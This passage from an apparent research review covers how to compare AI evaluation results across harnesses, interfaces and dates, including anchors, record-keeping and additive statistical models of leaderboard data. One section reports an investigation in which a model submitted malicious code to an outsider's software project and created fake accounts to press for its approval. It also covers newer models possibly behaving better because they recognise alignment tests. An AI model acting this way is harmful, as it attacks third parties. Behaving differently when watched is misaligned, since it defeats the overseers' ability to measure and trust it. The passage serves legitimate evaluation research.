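To use an open-weight model as an anchor, the investigator needs to keep the weights and the serving software, and preferably use the same hardware. Fixing the model's name on a hosting service is not enough. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the names of their open-weight models and the versions of their agents, but the hosts chose which build answered, and the researchers have no record of it. An anchor model can run inside some commercial harnesses, as when the MedicalHarness researchers connected their own models to Codex and Claude Code. Ordinary chat products don't allow this, so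 for them an anchor can reveal changes in the tasks or the grader but not in the product's harness.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes checking a language-model judge for drift by mixing a fixed set of human-scored answers, or anchors, into the answers it evaluates. If the judge's scores on the anchors change, the judge has drifted.

### When newer models recognise the test

Even a perfectly controlled comparison of two models can mislead if one of them more often recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) met this problem when investigating a July 2026 incident, as summarised in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). In the incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project during a cybersecurity exercise with real internet access, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

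The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes two experiments. In the first, the researchers replayed the incident in a simulation. They took the summary of earlier work that the harness had passed to Mythos 5, edited it to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let various models continue from there. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 such edits.

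Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. A question in a chat window and a task in an agent harness can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model.

The second experiment put eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider was:

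| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's later models look far safer than Mythos 5, but mentions that they might be in an alignment test also appeared much more often in their reasoning. Such mentions appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from training.

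A simple calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Let *r* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test. The measured rate is then

*Y* = *r* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognises the test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. To match Opus 5's 1% attack rate, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. A lower recognition rate could still easily explain part of the fall from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.

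We can't tell from a model's written reasoning how often it suspects a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of cases, but identified one in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The question may have prompted some of those answers. The models' stated reasons for holding back are a little more encouraging. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But a model that suspects a test might give the same reasons.

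One can run each model on two versions of every scenario, a more realistic one and a less realistic one with stronger clues that it is a test. If the newer models' advantage shrinks in the more realistic version, recognizing the test probably contributed to that advantage. Discarding the runs in which a model voices suspicion would not separate the effects, because the most blatant scenarios may both arouse the most suspicion and be the most tempting.

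GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. Recognising a simulation can make a model more willing to act, while recognising an alignment test can make it less willing. Investigators should therefore record the two separately.

### What to record

A later researcher can build a bridge only from what the first one kept. Joshi argues that a claim about a hosted model should state the model's name, the period of testing, the measuring instrument and the settings under which the model ran. For comparisons between surfaces, a fuller record would include:

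| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | The name requested and the exact version the provider reported |
| Time | The start time of every run, and the order of the conditions |
| Harness | Its version, the full system prompt and the tool descriptions |
| Interface | The endpoint, the message format and the tools the agent actually used |
| Settings | Reasoning level, sampling and output limits, including any defaults |
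| Tasks | Exact wording, random seeds and the software environment |
| Grading | The parser, the grader's version and prompt, and its raw verdicts |
| Failures | Errors, time-outs, filtered requests and the reason for each exclusion |
| Results | The full transcript and score of every run, including repeats |
| Anchor | The stored weights, serving software and hardware |

Recording only the requested settings is not enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared results from June and August under one fixed model name and found that one component of the measured bias had halved, while another was exactly the same. The model had used its reasoning mode in 59% of repeats in June, but used it in 100% when the researchers changed the settings to try to restore the earlier behaviour. A record of the settings alone would not have shown this difference.

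Joshi's records have a gap of this kind. They include the exact version the provider reported for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two models in the main comparison. Nothing suggests that either name led to an unexpected version, but the records aren't enough to rule it out.

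## Can a statistical model replace runs that can no longer be made?

A statistical model can estimate the result of a missing run if other runs link the missing AI model to the new surface. On two coding benchmarks, such estimates missed the real score by an average of 4 to 7 points. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to replace a run when the effect under study is about the same size. No statistical model can separate drift from the effect of changing surfaces if both happened at the same time.

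### Filling in a missing cell

In the four-model example, the provider retired M1 before anyone could test it on surface B. The simplest estimate assumes that effects add up:

score = overall level + model effect + surface effect.

The pinned model M3 broke constraints in 10% of tasks on surface A and 16% on surface B, so the estimated surface effect is +6 percentage points. M1 broke constraints in 30% of tasks on A, so adding this effect gives an estimated rate of 36% on B. With 100 independent tasks per cell, the 95% interval for M1's rate on B is 23% to 49%, even if the additive assumption is exactly right.

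The estimate also depends on the scale on which effects are added. By the same arithmetic, a model with a 4% violation rate on B would have a rate of −2% on A. Statisticians usually avoid impossible values by adding effects on the log-odds scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, M1's estimate for B is 42% instead of 36%, and M3's results can't show which is right. Effects that add up exactly on one scale generally interact on the other.

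The same method works for harnesses, and *Finding the Right Fit* provides real scores for testing it. Its authors ran five models in each of four harnesses. These are some of the results on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with one score hidden:

| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | hidden |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 60% |

GPT-6 Astra gained 11 points in PI. An additive model assumes Claude would gain the same amount, which gives an estimate of 68%, but *Finding the Right Fit* reports that Claude scored 30%. The 38-point error equals the interaction between these two models and two harnesses.

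That is the worst case in the table, and using more models helps. The other four models averaged 2.5 points lower in PI than in the other three harnesses. Subtracting this from Claude's average of 44.4% in those three harnesses gives 41.9%, which is still 12 points too high. Hiding each of the 20 scores in turn and estimating it from the other 19 gives an average error of 7.6 points. Using the model's average in its other three harnesses gives an average error of 6.2 points, so adjusting for harness effects made the estimates slightly worse here. Part of both errors is noise, since a score on 63 tasks can have a standard error of 6 points.

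### Why the table needs links

An additive estimate is possible only if the right models and harnesses have run together. Consider this hypothetical table:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model P** | 50% | 60% | no run |
| **Model Q** | 40% | no run | no run |
| **Model R** | no run | no run | 70% |

Model Q's estimated score in harness 2 is 50%, because P gained 10 points there. But harness 3 has run only with model R, so nobody can tell whether R is a strong model or harness 3 is a strong harness. All of these explanations fit the observed scores perfectly:

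| Model R compared with P | Harness 3 compared with harness 1 | Predicted score of R in harness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | 70% |
| 0 | +20 | 50% |
| −15 | +35 | 35% |

Running R in harness 1, or P in harness 3, would settle the question if the effects are additive, but running R on more tasks in harness 3 would not help.

The general requirement is *connectedness*. An additive model can compare two AI models only if a chain of models links them, where each model has run in the same harness as the next. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* includes a short proof, which considers two sets of effects that both fit every score. If the second set raises one model's effect by some amount, it must lower the effect of each harness that ran with that model by the same amount, and so raise the effect of every other model that ran in those harnesses by that amount. All the models in the chain therefore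 move together, and the differences between them stay fixed.

That study applied the idea to a leaderboard of nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 harnesses. Nine of the models ran on every benchmark. One harness was used on eight benchmarks, and a second shared harness linked the ninth to the rest. These overlaps make it possible to compare models that never ran in the same harness.

A connected table can still depend on very few links. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models and two harnesses formed 14 pairs, so only one model ran in both. If that model did unusually well or badly in one harness, the effect would look like a general difference between the harnesses within that benchmark.

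The shortage of links limits what the leaderboard can show about models. The researchers calculated a reliability coefficient, where 1 means a ranking reflects only lasting differences and 0 means it reflects none. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems (a particular model in a particular harness) and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the figure for models by at most 0.097, because more tasks don't show how a model would perform in other harnesses.

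Statistical software can return estimates even when a link is missing. When the researchers removed one benchmark as a check, one harness was no longer connected to the rest of the table, but the estimated variance shares barely changed. Stable estimates are therefore not evidence that the table is connected.

### Bulut's analysis of SWE-bench Verified

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested this approach on 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from Python projects. The analysis uses this equation:

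log-odds that run *r* solves task *j* = β₀ + μ + γ + δ − *x*ⱼβ − εⱼ

- β₀ sets the overall level.
- μ is the effect of the model used in the run.
- γ is the effect of the harness.
- δ is the pair term, the part of the run's ability that the model and harness effects don't explain.
- *x*ⱼβ is the part of the task's difficulty that its known features predict. Here the feature is the software project the task comes from, which explains 7% of the variation in difficulty.
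- εⱼ is the rest of the task's difficulty.

The equation treats μ, γ, δ and ε as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero. The variances of μ, γ and δ show how much of the spread in ability is associated with the model, the harness and the pair, respectively. Setting δ to zero for every run makes the equation purely additive, so a statistical test can check whether additivity holds.

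Of the 111 models in the table, 93 appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran with only one model. If a run is the only evidence about both its model and its harness, the equation splits that run's ability roughly in proportion to the estimated variances. Whatever the true cause of an advantage, it would attribute 53% to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the pair.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a *connected core*. To find it, one repeatedly removes every run whose model appears in only one harness or whose harness appears with only one model, until no more runs drop out. This is stricter than connectedness, and the hypothetical table above would lose all its runs. The SWE-bench core has 35 runs, with ten models and ten harnesses. The table also shows results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark:

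| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The shares in the SWE-bench core are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness and 2% to 14% for the pair.

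The harness share fell from 38% to 14% mainly because the estimated model variance rose from 1.66 to 5.11. The harness variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, and if the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the harness share in the core would have been 30%. Better separation of models from harnesses cannot fully explain the change, because it would move variance from one to the other without changing the total, which doubled from 3.1 to 6.3. The ten models in the core probably differ more in ability than the models in the full set, although ten models give only a rough estimate. The shift in shares therefore partly reflects which models remained.

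Bad data can also distort the pair term. Bulut excluded two runs whose files contradicted their reported scores, including a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6% whose file marked every task as unsolved. Including them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. Only 41 of the original 168 runs had a reported score, so Bulut could not check the rest for the same fault.

### Predicting hidden runs

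Bulut tested the equation's predictions by hiding a fifth of the SWE-bench runs at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the hidden scores. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The "simple sum" is the model's average score plus the harness's average score, minus the overall average.

| What the remaining runs included | Hidden runs | Equation | Model's average | Simple sum |
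|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model and harness together | 24 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Both, but never together | 36 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| Only the model or only the harness | 83 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Neither | 23 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The second row most closely matches the case of a retired model and a new harness. The equation's error was 7.4 points, about the same as the 7.2-point error from using the model's average in other harnesses, so estimating the harness effect did not improve accuracy. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and harnesses overlap more, the error was 4.1 points with the equation and 4.9 with the model's average.

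The simple sum did badly in that row, probably because it counts the same strength twice. A harness run mostly with strong models has a high average, and the sum counts those models' ability as the harness's.

An average error of 7.4 points is more than twice the 3.4-point average gap between APIs and chat products in the audit by Wang, Baumann and colleagues. The equation's main advantage over a plain average is that it also estimates uncertainty. Its 95% intervals contained the true ability for 94% of the 36 unseen pairs, but for only 58% of repeat runs of known pairs. Runs with the same labels evidently differed by more than the equation predicted, perhaps because the harness had changed between them.

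Bulut also simulated leaderboards with 15 models and six harnesses to see what limits the predictions. Predictions for unseen pairs were off by about 5 points when the pair term had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, and by 14 to 15 points when it was 1.0. Running more of the possible pairs improved the predictions, but adding tasks helped little. The estimated standard deviations in the real data were between 0.3 and 0.6, closer to the favourable case. But the simulated data followed the same equation Bulut fitted to them, and the missing pairs were chosen at random, which is not how models are retired.

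### Are the effects additive?

Two earlier studies of coding leaderboards came to opposite conclusions about whether a harness's effect depends on the model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, concluded that an agent's ability is the sum of a model ability and a harness ability, with no interaction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that which of two harnesses performs better can depend on the model.

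The main evidence for additivity is that it predicts well. Ge and colleagues predicted which SWE-bench Verified tasks an unseen pair would solve. Their AUC, which measures how well the predictions separate solved attempts from failed ones, was 0.930. Predicting from each task's average success rate alone gave 0.852, and fitting to all the data, including the hidden runs, gave 0.949.

But this measure hardly tests additivity. In a related test, Ge and colleagues tried several ways of combining the two abilities. Adding them gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the higher or only the lower gave 0.937. These rules describe very different agents but predict almost equally well, because task difficulty provides most of the information. Also, 46 of the 72 harnesses in their combined data occur only once, so the estimated ability of such a harness can largely reflect the strength of the one model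 it ran with.

Liu and colleagues tested directly for interactions between model and harness in the nine cases they found where two models had both run in the same two harnesses. Six of the interactions were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In one case, the harness Agentless did better than EPAM's agent with GPT-4o but worse with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an interaction of 75.5 tasks out of 500, or 15.1 percentage points.

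Part of this interaction may be harness drift. EPAM submitted three runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, and Liu and colleagues used their average, 263. Using only the lowest-scoring run would have reduced the interaction to about 2 points and put Agentless ahead with both models, while using only the highest would have raised it to about 25 points. The tests resampled tasks but not runs, so their p-values don't account for this variation. Using the best run for each pair instead of the average still left five significant interactions, so the choice of EPAM run doesn't explain them all.

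Liu and colleagues also report that an additive model explained 98.9% of the variation in 20 cells. This is weaker support for additivity than the figure suggests, because the model had 16 free parameters and would explain about 79% of the variation on average even if the cells contained random numbers.

Bulut's results partly support both sides. Tests rejected strict additivity on both benchmarks, but the interaction between model and harness was small compared with the differences between models. In 15 comparisons of two models run in the same two harnesses, the models changed order only twice, both times with a small gap between them. Models differ more than harnesses on these leaderboards, so an interaction can easily reorder two harnesses without reordering two models. It can still reorder models of similar strength, as happened to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Finding the Right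 Fit*.

The pair term has a standard deviation of 0.54 across all SWE-bench runs, and an increase of one standard deviation is still enough to raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to 63%. Leaving the term out attributes some of that variation to the harness, whose share in the SWE-bench core rises from 14% to 19%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used an additive model of this kind and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. It had no interaction term, so it could not show whether the best harness differs between models.

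Besides interaction, the pair term includes run-to-run noise and differences not shown in the labels, such as a new harness version or more attempts. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues could separate noise from interaction because they ran every pair three times, but most public leaderboards have one run per pair.

Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may fail as developers train models alongside particular harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the base models varied much less.

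These leaderboards measure only task completion, and additive estimates can be badly wrong for other behaviours. In Gringras's sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered the rate at which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion by 16.8 percentage points. Llama 4's rate without map-reduce was 11.0%. Subtracting 16.8 points from that gives an impossible −5.8%, and applying the equivalent change in log-odds gives about 6%, but Llama 4's measured rate with map-reduce was 29.8%.

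### What no statistical model can recover

Suppose every run on surface A took place in March and every run on surface B in September. The change for each model is then

surface effect + date effect.

If the total is +6 points, the surface could have contributed 6 and the date nothing, or the surface 2 and the date 4. As with model R and harness 3, the two effects can't be separated, because surface B has been observed on only one date. Adding more models or tasks would only measure the total more precisely. A random-effects analysis would still produce a split, but the split would come from its assumptions. Only a run in which surface and date don't change together can separate their effects, such as a bridging run on surface A in September.

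Drift in one model, such as M2, is no easier to recover, because it looks like an interaction between that model and the surface. The runs in Bulut span almost three years, but its equation has no term for dates and groups all versions of a harness under one name. Any drift is therefore mixed into the model, harness and pair effects.

A statistical model also cannot separate factors that always occur together, such as a chat product's interface and its hidden harness. Leaderboard data have a similar problem because teams choose and tune the AI model and harness together. Bulut, like Liu and colleagues, states that the estimates are not causal, so an estimated harness effect does not predict what would happen if someone switched harnesses.

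Analysts also cannot measure how a new harness would have affected a retired model, so the estimate assumes that the effect would have been similar to the effect on surviving models. If the harness would have affected a whole generation of older models differently, the estimates for those models would all be too high or all be too low, and averaging over more retired models would not remove the error. An analyst could let the harness effect vary with ability, but would have to extrapolate if every surviving model is stronger than the retired ones.

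### Testing a model before it disappears

Running even a few real tasks can be more informative than a prediction. Ge and colleagues compared an additive prediction with short tests of 30 unseen pairs and found the prediction about as accurate as a test on ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, starting from the prediction made almost no difference.

A short test can be made more accurate for its length by choosing each new task to match the current estimate of the agent's ability, because tasks that are far too easy or too hard add little information. In Bulut's analysis, 25 tasks chosen this way estimated the full SWE-bench score to within 3.2 points on average, compared with 4.8 for 25 random tasks and 7.4 for the prediction without any tasks. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of a full run at $350 to $500, so 25 tasks would cost roughly $20.

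When a provider announces that it will retire a model, an investigator could therefore test it on the new surface during the notice period. Such a short test is enough to measure overall ability because the difficulties of the 500 tasks are already known. Measuring rare behaviours, such as constraint violations, takes far more runs.
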